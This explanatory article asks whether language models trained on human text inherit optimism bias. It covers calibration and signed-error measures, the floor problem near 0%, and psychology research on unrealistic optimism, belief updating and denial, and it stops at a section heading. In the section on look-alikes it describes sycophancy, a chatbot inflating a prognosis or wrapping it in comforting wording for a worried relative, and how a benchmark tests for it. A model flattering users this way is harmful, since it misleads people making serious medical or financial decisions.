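# Do language models trained on human text inherit optimism bias about bad outcomes?

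## What the question means and how a lean toward good outcomes is measured

Optimism bias is the tendency to judge good outcomes more likely, or bad outcomes less likely, than the evidence or later events support. Psychologists have long described it in people but still argue about how much of it is real. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by imitating text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the same bias, though this is hard to test.

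Suppose 2 of every 100 patients with a certain advanced cancer recover. A patient's daughter describes the case to a chatbot and asks for the chance of recovery. The chatbot answers 12% and adds that some people do beat the odds. Its estimate is six times too high, but this error alone doesn't show that the model is biased toward good outcomes. The model might overestimate all rare events, including disasters, or it might give doctors the correct 2% and raise the figure for worried relatives. The same ambiguity would arise if a banker asked whether a firm with two months of cash will survive the year and got an estimate that was too high.

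### How a language model comes to state a probability

Training starts with text prediction. The network learns from a large sample of internet text to compute a probability for each possible next word, given the words before it (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*). This stage produces a base model. To generate text, a program picks a word using the network's probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how the program picks. Near 0 it takes the most likely word, while at 1 it draws words in proportion to the learned probabilities.

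A base model assigns probabilities to words. After "the patient made a full", it will give "recovery" a very high probability, but that probability doesn't measure how many patients recover.

Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Capability gains increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international scientific assessment of that name. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and training pushes the assistant toward answers that the second model scores highly. This process does not check forecasts against outcomes, and a rater who prefers one prognosis to another usually cannot know what happened to the patient. RLHF could therefore,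 in principle, change the assistant's forecasts as well as its tone.

Researchers get a probability from such a model by asking for one, and the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) uses a forecasting prompt that requires a number between 0 and 1 under all circumstances and includes the instruction "If for some reason you can't answer, pick the base rate". The base rate is how often such things happen in general. When a model writes out its reasoning before giving the number, the number depends on that reasoning.

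Zhu and Griffiths asked four models the same questions five times each at temperature 1, and the models' probabilities varied, more around 50% than near 0 or 100%. Stated confidence also tends to be a round number. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models rated their confidence in their own answers, mostly with multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. If models also round to multiples of 5 when they forecast events, they can't give a probability between 0% and 5%, the range that includes the cancer patient example.

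A model may also not act on the probability it states. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on three sets of test questions. The models' stated confidence held steady and predicted their errors as well as before, but they failed to use it to decide when to abstain. A model might therefore give an accurate estimate of 2% and still recommend another round of treatment, which a study of stated probabilities alone would miss.

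### Optimism and its look-alikes

Overconfidence is the error that researchers most often confuse with optimism. It means being surer of one's answer or ability than one's record justifies, whether or not the answer is good news. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave five models reasoning problems with known answers and asked how likely each reply was to be correct. The models overestimated that chance by 20% to 60%. Human participants got 66% of the questions right and thought they had got 70%. This is strong evidence of overconfidence, but it does little to answer the daughter's question, because the answers to reasoning problems aren't good or bad news.

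A forecast can be overconfident but pessimistic, or underconfident but optimistic. *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on measuring calibration, defines overconfidence relative to the outcome the forecaster gives more than a 50% chance. If a model states a 5% chance of recovery for patients of whom 20% recover, it gives death a 95% chance when only 80% die, so it is overconfident and pessimistic. The reply of 12% where 2% recover gives death an 88% chance when 98% die, so it is underconfident and optimistic.

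Sycophancy is telling users what they believe or want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Because it depends on who is asking, an experimenter can test for it by changing the asker and keeping the case the same. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), a test of directional bias in language models, changed "a person is considering" to "you are considering" or "your friend is considering". The estimates moved by less than 2 points in the two models checked. This is decent evidence that those models were not adjusting their estimates to suit the person addressed, but the test is mild. The word "you" gives the user a stake in the answer without revealing any hope or opinion for the model to flatter, while the daughter's message would probably reveal both.

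A reply can also surround an accurate number with comforting wording. If it states 2% and then spends three paragraphs on remissions, the forecast is right but the impression may be badly wrong. Using words in place of numbers makes this worse. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn eleven expressions into percentages and compared the results with a benchmark drawn from 20 studies of people. The models read "possible" as about 51% on average, against about 37% for people. Some people take the word to mean nearly zero and others nearly 50%. "Recovery is possible" is therefore true of the cancer patient, but the daughter could take it to mean almost any chance up to 50%.

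Petridis and colleagues also found that most models give "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people do. The words came with no event attached, good or bad, and the models rated "likely" and "probable" above the human figures too, so the gap isn't optimism. The shift was about 2 points larger for the negative words, a difference the researchers call suggestive. The gap could even make a model sound gloomier than its number. If a model writes "unlikely" for a chance that people would describe less harshly, readers will infer a lower number than the model's.

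### Calibration error, the Brier score and signed error

We can check the stated probabilities by comparing them with what happened. Let *p* be the stated probability of the good outcome in one of *N* cases, and let *y* be 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not.

The Brier score is the average squared miss:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Scores are lower when forecasts match the frequencies and when they separate the cases that turn out well from those that do not.

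Calibration is narrower: events given 30% should happen about 30% of the time. To measure it, researchers sort the forecasts into bins, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin they take the gap between the average forecast and the share of good outcomes, ignore its sign, and weight it by the number of cases:

Calibration error = Σ over bins (cases in bin / N) × |average forecast − share of good outcomes|

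Signed error keeps the direction:

Signed error = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)

This is simply the average forecast minus how often the good outcome occurred. A positive value is optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

Signed calibration errors are easy to misread across studies, which can differ in the direction of subtraction and in the event they predict. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists 82 measures, including an "expected signed calibration error" that subtracts forecasts from outcomes, so a negative value means the forecasts are too high. The choice of event matters because medical models usually predict the bad outcome, which makes overestimation pessimistic. In an example from *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), a heart-disease model that overestimated risk would have selected 206 of every 1,000 middle-aged and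 older men for treatment, compared with 110 for a well-calibrated model. The paper also describes models that overestimate the chance of a live birth after IVF, where the same statistical error is optimistic and gives couples false hope.

Suppose there are 200 struggling companies: 100 in a weak group, of which 20 recover, and 100 in a stronger group, of which 70 recover. Four forecasters each miss the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both groups. The last column gives the calibration slope, which Van Calster and colleagues recommend for judging the spread of forecasts. Forecasts are too moderate if the slope is above 1 and too extreme if it is below 1.

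| Forecaster | Weak group (20% recover) | Stronger group (70% recover) | Calibration error | Brier score | Signed error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 30% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.195 | +0.10 | 1.00 |
| Pessimist | 10% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.195 | −0.10 | 0.86 |
| Hedger | 30% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.195 | 0 | 1.78 |
| Extremist | 10% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.195 | 0 | 0.62 |

All four forecasters get the same results on the two standard scores. Cho and Koshiyama criticize existing tests of language models on these grounds, because a calibration error of 5 points is compatible with uniform optimism, uniform pessimism or neither. Much of the published work on model forecasting reports only the unsigned scores, which can't show the direction of a bias.

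Signed error distinguishes the optimist from the pessimist, but it doesn't reveal the errors of the hedger and the extremist, because their misses cancel out. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns about this problem and recommends reporting a signed measure alongside an unsigned one. Even the two together can mislead. A forecaster who gives every company a 45% chance of recovery has zero signed error and zero calibration error, because 90 of the 200 do recover, but these forecasts don't distinguish weak firms from strong ones. Their Brier score of 0.248 is worse than that of any forecaster in the table.

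### The floor problem

Optimism would do the most harm in hopeless situations, where the probability of a good outcome is close to zero, but these are also the situations where it is easiest to find optimism by mistake. A forecast cannot go below 0%, so if the true probability is 2%, a forecast can be at most 2 points too low but up to 98 points too high. Almost any careless forecaster will therefore guess too high on average.

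Take a forecaster who pulls every probability a fifth of the way toward 50%:

stated probability = 0.8 × true probability + 10%

The rule turns a true 2% into 11.6%, close to the chatbot's reply to the daughter, and a true 98% into 88.4%. This forecaster would look markedly optimistic if tested only on dying patients and markedly pessimistic if tested only on patients recovering from routine surgery, even though the rule doesn't favor good outcomes.

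Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, derived this rule for people by assuming only that memory is faulty. Suppose someone recalls 100 past cases, of which 2 recovered and 98 died, and misremembers each with probability *d* = 10%. On average, they correctly recall 1.8 of the recoveries and misremember 9.8 of the deaths as recoveries, so they estimate a recovery rate of 11.6%. In general, the average estimate is P + d − 2dP, where P is the true proportion. The errors push it toward 50% because the more common outcome offers more cases to misremember. Zhu and Griffiths favour another account, in which a judge draws a few mental samples and blends them with a prior expectation centred on 50%. With eight samples and a flat prior, their formula also gives 11.6%. They tested four language models, now old, on questions about English weather and world politics, and found this kind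 of shrinkage in all four, though less in the larger ones.

Newer models also hedge. In *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a forecasting system built from language models, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) write that the models often state 60% where 85% would be right, and 95% for things that are certain. The first error moves the forecast about 70% of the way toward 50%, and the second moves it 10% of the way, so the one-fifth shift in the example is plausible. In one case they reproduce, OpenAI's o3 was asked whether a swimming record would survive the month, a question with no clearly good or bad outcome. The model reached 98% in its reasoning, then subtracted a point "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". Alur and colleagues suspect that RLHF causes the hedging, but they did not test this. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports similar caution in a comparison with betting markets. For outcomes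 that did happen, models mostly gave lower probabilities than the market, even where the market was nearly certain.

This is compatible with the finding that models are overconfident, because the two results concern different probabilities. A model can be far too confident that its answer to a puzzle is correct and still be underconfident when forecasting whether an event will occur.

In hopeless cases, hedging can inflate a forecast more than real optimism does. Suppose an optimist doubles the odds of every good outcome, turning 2% into 3.9% and 98% into 99.0%. The optimist overestimates the dying patient's chances by about 2 points, while the neutral hedger overestimates them by nearly 10. A study confined to hopeless cases would therefore wrongly rank the hedger as more optimistic.

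The remedy is to pair each patient who has a 2% chance of recovery with another who has a 98% chance. The hedger's errors are then +9.6 and −9.6 points, which cancel, while the optimist's errors are both positive. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) make the same point about research on people in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*. Unbiased error makes people overestimate rare events and underestimate common ones, so a fair study has to include both rare and common examples of good and bad events.

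An easier kind of mirrored test needs no record of outcomes. It words a single case in two ways, asking once for the chance that the patient recovers and once for the chance that the patient does not. Cho and Koshiyama use such pairs, and their Skew index adds the two answers and subtracts 100. This test correctly doesn't flag the hedger, whose answers of 11.6% and 88.4% add up to 100%. But it misses a consistent optimist, who answers 30% and 70% when the truth is 20% and 80%. It can also flag acquiescence, the habit of giving a high number to any statement, because that raises both answers. So reworded pairs cannot replace cases with known outcomes.

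Checking forecasts against known outcomes requires many cases when the chance of recovery is very low. Among 100 patients with a 2% chance each, there is a 13% probability that nobody recovers, and a forecaster who said 2% would then look slightly optimistic. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. At a 2% recovery rate, that means about 10,000 patients. Lane points out that the standard score also barely reflects errors at such low probabilities, because it measures differences in percentage points and ignores ratios. A model that gives a 2% chance of recovery when the true chance is 0.2% overstates it tenfold, but its calibration error is only 0.018.

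## Human optimism about future events and the dispute over whether it is real

A language model can inherit optimism from people only if they have it and express it in writing. Psychologists have studied this optimism for more than forty years and still disagree about how much of it exists, mainly because people with no bias can look optimistic when researchers ask them about rare events.

### How students rated their own chances

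In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Weinstein (1980) gave 258 college students a list of 42 events, 18 good and 24 bad, and asked how their own chances of experiencing each one compared with their classmates'. On average, the students rated their chances as higher than their classmates' for the good events and lower for the bad ones. Students who thought they were more likely than average to enjoy their first job outnumbered those who thought they were less likely by about six to one. The ratio for a high starting salary was about four to one. For a drinking problem, students who thought they were less likely than average to develop one outnumbered those who thought they were more likely by about seven to one.

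The comparison doesn't require knowing a particular student's true risk of divorce, which nobody knows. A student who expects to do better than average may well be right, but a whole class can't do better than its own average. If everyone's rating is accurate, the ratings above average should cancel the ratings below it, so Weinstein took a nonzero group mean as a sign of bias.

It is well established that people tend to rate their own risk as lower than other people's. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Susceptibility to Health Problems*, Weinstein mailed a questionnaire on 32 hazards to a random sample of people in central New Jersey and found this tendency among the 296 who took part, whatever their age, sex, education or occupation. In 2020, Chan and Feldman repeated a related study, Weinstein (1984), in *Why it won't happen to me* and found the same tendency, but weaker, at about 0.4 of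 a standard deviation. Researchers dispute whether such answers show a bias.

### How unbiased people can look optimistic

Harris and Hahn (2011) argued in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: a cautionary note* that even unbiased people would give the pattern of answers Weinstein found. Harris and colleagues later restated the argument using lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get.

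Imagine 100 people who know their own future perfectly. They rate their risk on the usual scale, which runs from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). The 6 who will get lung cancer circle +3. The other 94 know that their risk is zero, which is only a little below the average of 6%, so they circle −1. The group mean is

0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

A researcher would report optimism even though every answer was correct. The ratings would average zero only if the 6 people circled a number nearly 16 times as far from zero as the others did, but the scale stops at 3.

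A longer scale doesn't fully solve this, because small samples tend to miss rare cases. A random sample of 100 is more likely to contain fewer than 6 future patients than more than 6. If it contains 5, the mean falls to −0.80.

Real people know neither their future nor the base rate. As the previous section explained, unbiased error makes people overestimate rare events. This makes them look optimistic, rather than pessimistic, when they compare themselves with others. Suppose 5% of people get a disease, and a family history of it occurs in 80% of those who will get it and 20% of those who won't. Everyone wrongly believes that the base rate is 20% but correctly combines that belief with their own family history using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence. People with a family history then put their risk at 50%, and people without one put it at 6%. If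 the disease really struck 20% of people, 32% would have a family history and the average estimate would be 20%. Because only 23% have one, the average estimate is 16%. On average, people therefore overestimate their own risk about threefold while rating themselves 4 points safer than the 20% they believe is average.

This account and real optimism predict different answers about rare good events. All three mechanisms push a group's answers toward whatever happens to most people, and most people never get a rare disease or win a rare prize. An optimist should still expect to win the prize, while the unbiased people in these examples would rate themselves less likely than average to win it. Weinstein's good events included owning a home and living past 80, which are common enough that both explanations predict the same answers.

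### Five studies that control for the artifacts

Harris and colleagues tested the prediction on 102 female students at Cardiff University, using 40 events, mostly from Weinstein's list, with some rarer good events added. The students rated themselves less likely than average to experience the bad events, as people usually do, with a mean of −0.32 on a scale from −5 to +5. They also rated themselves less likely than average to experience the good events, with a mean of −0.46.

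Salaries show the pattern. The students thought they were more likely than average to start on more than £20,000 (+0.40), less likely to start on more than £30,000 (−0.84) and less likely still to start on more than £40,000 (−1.38). Someone who was simply hopeful about money should have given an above-average rating at every level. Among the bad events, the students thought they were less likely than average to get lung cancer (−1.21) but slightly more likely to get cancer of any kind (+0.34), which they thought was much more common. Across all the events, the students' beliefs about how common each event was explained 58% of the variation in their ratings, and how desirable they found it explained no further variation.

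This is strong evidence against reading Weinstein's comparisons as wishful thinking, but it doesn't prove the statistical account. Another possible explanation that doesn't involve hope is egocentrism, where people think about their own chances and forget that the average person's chances are low too. Harris and colleagues accept that their first study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

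The other four studies dropped the comparison with an average person. Harris and colleagues gave everyone the same information about a risk and changed only who would suffer from it:

- In one, 96 students saw a grid in which black squares stood for hospital beds infected with an often fatal virus. Half estimated the chance that they themselves would get an infected bed, and half estimated it for a student called Sarah. The estimates didn't differ reliably, and the slight trend was toward higher risk for oneself.
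- In an online study of 389 Americans, people estimated the chance of two or more sixes in four rolls of a die. In one version they, or a poor student called Alex, would lose $100 if the sixes came up, and in another nothing depended on it. A second scenario dropped a container that would either poison a city's water or slightly change its taste. People gave higher probabilities when the outcome was bad, and it made no reliable difference whether the victim was themselves.
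- The last two used real money. Participants at University College London estimated the chance of drawing a red counter, which in some conditions would cost them or another player £5. Neither study found lower estimates for one's own loss, and in the second one people rated their own loss as likelier than someone else's.

The first of the money studies also shows how signed error can mislead. One of the six counters was red and there were four draws, with the counter replaced each time, so the true chance of at least one red was 52%. Participants put it at 46% on average when £5 was at stake and at 37% when nothing was. The prospect of losing money had raised the estimate, and the underestimate came from poor arithmetic about repeated draws. Without the neutral condition, the 6-point underestimate of a loss would have looked like optimism.

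The four experiments have weak points. In that same study, a check question suggested that participants hadn't registered whether the loss would be their own, and many were surprised to keep the £5. The stakes were small or imaginary. Participants were also given all the information they needed, whereas in life people choose what to read and, as Harris and colleagues acknowledge, may avoid bad news. None of the experiments included a good outcome, so they didn't test whether people exaggerate the chance of something they badly want.

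### Do people learn more from good news?

A newer method does not ask people to compare themselves with others. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) scanned the brains of 19 people while asking them how likely each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease, was to happen to them. After each answer, participants saw the average probability for someone in similar circumstances. In a second session, they estimated all 80 again.

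The researchers illustrate the task with cancer, at an average risk of 30%. A person who first said 40% gets good news and might come down to 31%, while a person who first said 10% gets bad news and might go up only to 14%. The participants showed a similar pattern, coming down by roughly 7 points for every 10 points of error when their first estimate was too high and going up by roughly 3 when it was too low. All 19 showed some difference of this kind. They remembered the good and bad figures equally well, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference. In the scans, activity in part of the right frontal cortex tracked the size of bad-news errors less closely in people who scored high on a questionnaire about optimism.

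In *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued that this asymmetry is also a statistical artifact, because people know things about themselves that the average leaves out.

A resident whose precautions halve her odds of being robbed should put her own risk at 33% if she believes that half of all residents get robbed. When the screen shows an average of 30%, she should lower her estimate to just under 18%. The experimenter records this fall of almost 16 points as a response to good news, because 30% is lower than 33%. If she had instead believed that 20% of residents get robbed, she would have put her own risk at 11%, and she would raise it to just under 18% after seeing the same 30% average. The experimenter would record this rise of less than 7 points as a response to bad news. She appears to respond more than twice as strongly to good news,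 even though she halves the average odds in both cases.

Shah and colleagues found apparent optimism in simulated people who update by Bayes' theorem. They also ran five experiments and found no evidence of optimistic updating in any of them. When the events were good instead of bad, the asymmetry reversed and people seemed to learn more from bad news, as expected if it were an artifact. They cautioned that every available technique for analyzing the task has important weaknesses.

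In *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Garrett and Sharot (2017) responded to each point. The resident in the example is safer than average, and someone with twice the average odds would produce the opposite error, so the error depends on who takes part. In the simulation, 93% of the 52 imaginary people had personal evidence that lowered their risk, and on average it multiplied their odds by 0.70. Garrett and Sharot calculated the same figure for 32 real participants and got 1.12, which was not reliably different from 1, the value at which the artifact disappears. Those participants also strayed further from the Bayesian answer after bad news than after good news.

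The reply is most convincing about why the bias appeared to reverse for good events. Garrett and Sharot simulated people who picked a first estimate at random, saw the average and moved a random part of the way toward it. With the mostly low averages that Shah and colleagues had used in two experiments, these simulated people always looked optimistic about bad events and pessimistic about good ones. When an average is low, estimates can be too high by more than they can be too low, and larger errors lead to larger corrections. With averages centered on 50%, a false bias appeared only 5% of the time.

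Garrett and Sharot then ran the task with averages of that kind. They asked 227 people which everyday events had happened to them in the past four weeks, chose 54 of those events and gave them to 142 other people. For bad events, participants changed their estimates by 10.7 percentage points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. For good events, they changed them by 8.7 points after good news and 7.8 after bad news. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference for good events was less than one percentage point.

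Garrett and Sharot's sample probably makes people look more optimistic than they are. They dropped 56 of their 200 recruits because their questionnaire scores suggested depression, and the same research group had earlier reported that depressed people update without the bias. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of healthy people, but it makes the results less useful for predicting what a model learns from the internet, which includes writing by people with depression.

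### Later tests of the updating bias

In *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, Marks and Baines (2017) used half of the events from Shah and colleagues and made the errors more equal in size. For bad events, their 51 participants changed their estimates by 7.7 points after good news and 3.9 after bad news. For good events, the figures were 5.1 and 4.6, a difference that could easily be chance. The results therefore showed neither the flip nor clear optimism about good events. Marks and Baines still concluded that the bias is "general and pervasive", which goes further than their results.

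*Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (2017) compared people's answers with answers simulated from the Bayesian model that Shah and colleagues had proposed. People changed their answers more after good news than after bad news, a difference that the simulated answers did not show. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* also used Bayesian models but emphasized a widespread tendency for people to change their minds too little.

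The critics' best later argument came in *Optimism where there is none*, where Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) reported the same asymmetry for events that are neither good nor bad. If it held up, this finding would be very damaging to the optimism account, because neutral events give people nothing to be optimistic about. But Garrett and Sharot (2023) tried to replicate it in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* and failed. Much of this literature consists of two groups testing each other's claims, and each usually finds what it expected. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* suggested that the two groups design an experiment together, which would be more useful than further replies.

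Mobius, Niederle and colleagues, who belong to neither group, report some support in *Managing Self-Confidence*, and their design is harder to fault. They gave 656 undergraduates an IQ test and then noisy feedback on how the students ranked. They knew exactly how reliable the feedback was, so they could calculate how much the students should have changed their beliefs. The students gave too much weight to good feedback relative to bad. The study measured belief in one's own ability, which is closer to overconfidence than to a forecast about cancer, but it makes a general preference for welcome information more plausible.

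People probably do revise their estimates of their own misfortunes more after good news than after bad, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence for a similar effect with good events is thin. The effect may also be limited to estimates about oneself. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, Garrett and Sharot (2014) asked people to estimate risks in the population as well as their own. The population estimates also moved further after good news, but prior beliefs accounted for that difference and not for the one in people's estimates of their own risk.

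### Does wanting an outcome make it seem likelier?

Wishful thinking, in the strict sense, means that wanting an outcome makes a person judge it more likely. Researchers test for it by showing people the same evidence with different stories, so that the outcome is welcome in one and unimportant in another. Bar-Hillel and Budescu did this in 1995 and called the effect elusive. Harris and colleagues argue that the evidence for it is overstated, citing among other work a 2007 review by Krizan and Windschitl of how desirability influences optimism.

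In Vosgerau's 2010 experiments, people gave higher probabilities to both good and bad outcomes than to neutral ones, which suggests that having a stake in an outcome makes it seem more likely, whether it is good or bad. Vosgerau proposed that people mistake the excitement or dread an event produces for a sign that it will happen. De Molière and Harris later failed to replicate the result for good outcomes.

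The result for bad outcomes has held up better. In an earlier experiment by Harris, Corner and Hahn, people looked at a grid of apples and estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter would pick a bad one at random. They gave higher estimates when the bad apples were fatally poisonous than when they were sour. This severity effect appeared again in the die and container scenarios and in the first study with £5 at stake, but not in the second. It is the reverse of optimism bias because people judge worse outcomes to be more likely.

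### What there is for a model to inherit

If Harris and Hahn are right, Weinstein's comparisons contain little bias for a model to inherit. Most people who say they are less likely than average to get lung cancer are correct, because a minority carries most of the risk. A model trained on their statements would learn something true, and the distortion created by a seven-point scale would not appear in text written outside such studies.

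The updating asymmetry is a better candidate, but it concerns people's own misfortunes. A chatbot that gives a stranger's prognosis is closer to someone judging risks in the population, where prior beliefs explain the asymmetry. The daughter who asks about her parent falls between the two cases, because she isn't judging her own risk but has far more at stake than someone estimating the robbery rate.

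The severity effect has reasonable support and would make a model overestimate the probability of disasters. These experiments give little reason to expect that people, or a model that imitates them, will judge an outcome more likely just because it is good. But most of the experiments used students or online volunteers and involved events that were remote, imaginary or low-stakes. People who face a terminal diagnosis may judge their chances quite differently.

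## What people believe when the outlook is bad

A person with a fatal illness has a strong motive to believe good news. Denial, an extreme form of wishful thinking, is the refusal to accept a painful fact despite good evidence for it. A patient who talks about getting better can seem to be in denial, but may never have heard the prognosis, or may know it and prefer not to say it aloud.

### Why a false belief can be worth holding

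Economists have tried to explain why people would hold comforting beliefs that lead them into bad decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, start from the fact that people enjoy or dread the future before it arrives. Someone who expects to recover feels better today than someone who expects to die, whatever happens later. But people also act on their beliefs, and a false belief leads to worse choices. In the model, people hold whichever beliefs give them the highest average well-being once both effects count. With two periods, this means maximizing

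Well-being = ½ × (happiness expected, given the belief) + ½ × (average happiness obtained, given the true odds and the choices made)

A little optimism usually makes people better off. Suppose a worker with a 50% chance of a bonus comes to believe it is 51%. She gets the full pleasure of the extra hope, but her spending plans change only slightly. Because those plans were already the best ones for a 50% chance, the slight change does her almost no harm. Larger errors do more harm, so the theory predicts the most bias where mistakes matter least. Brunnermeier and Parker treat this weighing of pleasure against harm as unconscious and assume that people don't know their beliefs are biased.

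*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) adapts the model to Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disease. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the faulty gene, and everyone who carries it eventually falls ill. A blood test shows whether a person carries the gene.

Suppose a man's early symptoms put his risk of illness at 90%. Being healthy is worth 1 to him, being ill with the right plans in place is worth 0, and looking forward to something is worth half as much as having it. If he takes the test, he has a 10% chance of good news, so on average he gets 0.05 from anticipation and 0.10 from his health, or 0.15 in total. If he avoids the test and convinces himself that he is healthy, he gets 0.50 from anticipation and the same 0.10 from his health. But he will probably make the wrong plans, which will leave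 him worse off in the 90% of cases where he is ill.

| Cost of wrong plans if ill | Takes the test | In denial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (little he could have done) | 0.15 | 0.60 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.42 |
| 0.8 (a lot he could have done) | 0.15 | 0.60 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.12 |

Denial is better than the truth by 0.9 × (0.5 − harm from wrong plans), where 0.9 is his risk of being ill. Denial is therefore better whenever that harm is below 0.5, and its advantage is largest when he could have done nothing anyway. In the first row, denial gains him 0.27 over the truth at a 90% risk, but would gain him only 0.15 at a 50% risk. So when nothing can be done, worse odds make denial more attractive.

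The attraction stops abruptly when the bad outcome is certain, because Brunnermeier and Parker assume that nobody can believe in something impossible. In their example, people can be sure of winning the lottery only if they own a ticket. Under the same assumption, the cancer patient with a 2% chance of recovery can be completely confident of recovering, but a patient with no chance can't have any hope.

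The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole argue that people who know they tend to give up too soon can benefit from an inflated belief in success, because it keeps them going. Brunnermeier and Parker treat any change in behavior caused by a false belief as a loss, but in Bénabou and Tirole's account that change can be the reason for holding the belief. In medicine, hope should be strongest in patients who can do nothing if its purpose is comfort, and in patients facing a hard treatment that might work if its purpose is motivation.

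### Wishful thinking under threat

Surveys of patients can't easily show that fear causes hopeful beliefs, since frightened patients differ from calm ones in many other ways. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) instead induced fear experimentally. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. A tilt in one of those directions meant a one-in-three chance of a mild but unpleasant electric shock within eight seconds. Participants' answers didn't affect the shock, and they earned money for correct ones, so they had good reason to report what they saw.

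Participants identified 72.3% of the safe patches correctly and 68.6% of the dangerous ones. In three online experiments that replaced the shock with a loss of money, the gaps were about 17, 4 and 8 percentage points. The dangerous pattern changed during each experiment, so a habit of answering "left" can't explain the result. The statistical artifacts that complicate older studies of optimism can't explain it either.

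The researchers had predicted the size of the effect with a formula:

Wishful thinking = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here *q* is the chance of the shock, *Z* is how unpleasant it is, σ is how much the person dreads it, *M* is the payment for accuracy and λ is the mental effort of fooling oneself, which is greater when the evidence is clear. As predicted, wishful thinking was greater in all four experiments when the patterns were harder to read. The other predictions did much worse. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but didn't reliably increase wishful thinking. Raising the payment for accuracy, by as much as 200 times, reduced wishful thinking only in the fourth experiment, where participants could take up to 40 seconds to count colored dots, and then only among those who worked harder and became more accurate. People apparently do interpret unclear evidence as less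 threatening than it is, but they don't seem to weigh the comfort of doing so against the drawbacks in the way the theory describes.

The bias is also smaller when measured as a probability than the gaps in accuracy suggest. Participants in the shock experiment stated how confident they were, and on average they put the chance that they had seen the dangerous pattern at 48.6%. The true figure was 50%, so they were too optimistic by 1.4 points. Some participants consistently saw danger too often.

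A fifth experiment, with 600 people, compared losses with gains. Engelmann and colleagues again found wishful thinking about losses, but they found slight pessimism about gains. The result for gains is consistent with how weak the evidence is that people exaggerate the chance of good events. The result for losses is harder to reconcile with the severity effect, where people judged a bad outcome likelier because it was bad. Clarity may account for the difference. The participants who judged poisonous apples could see exactly how many there were, whereas those who saw a patch for 150 milliseconds could be unsure what they had seen. Many patients face similar uncertainty when they interpret a scan result or a doctor's vague phrase.

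### People at risk of Huntington's disease

Oster and colleagues had data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who had a close relative, usually a parent, with Huntington's disease and had not taken the genetic test when they joined the study. About every nine months, a clinician examined the participants for signs of the disease without telling them the result, and the participants rated their own chance of carrying the gene from 0 to 100. Only about 7% took the test in ten years, although the laboratory fee was $200 to $300.

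Untested people's beliefs about whether they carried the gene hardly responded to their symptoms. As the true chance rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, their average estimate rose from about 40% to just over 50%. Among those whose signs left the clinician at least 99% sure they had the gene, the average estimate was 52%, and 11% said there was no chance they had it. Untested people also lived as if they were healthy. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't, but untested people retired at the same rate as those who knew they didn't have it. Only untested people with the most advanced signs tended somewhat to retire earlier.

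This looks like denial, and it fits the prediction that people hold on to hope when a disease has no cure. But Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that the disease itself can cause unawareness by damaging brain regions that people need to notice their own impairments. Patients in the studies they review overrated their own abilities but rated other people's accurately. In one of these studies, participants had already tested positive, so they could hardly have been protecting a belief that they were healthy. Even so, half of those who developed visible symptoms didn't notice them at first.

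Klinowski and Paulsen also found that the share of people who said they had no chance of carrying the gene was highest among those with the most obvious symptoms. The economic model can't explain this. In the model, that share never rises with risk, because the harm from wrong plans eventually becomes too great. Brain damage would produce such a rise. Oster and colleagues had considered whether confusion caused the bias and argued against it, because people with mild signs also failed to update their beliefs. That argument is weak if unawareness begins years before diagnosis, as some of the medical studies suggest.

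The people without symptoms are a better test, since few of them would have had brain damage. They were only mildly optimistic, putting their risk at about 40%, while the model predicts they would put it at zero. Their estimate may even be close to correct, because people who reach middle age without symptoms have a less than even chance of carrying the gene.

### Patients who thought chemotherapy might cure them

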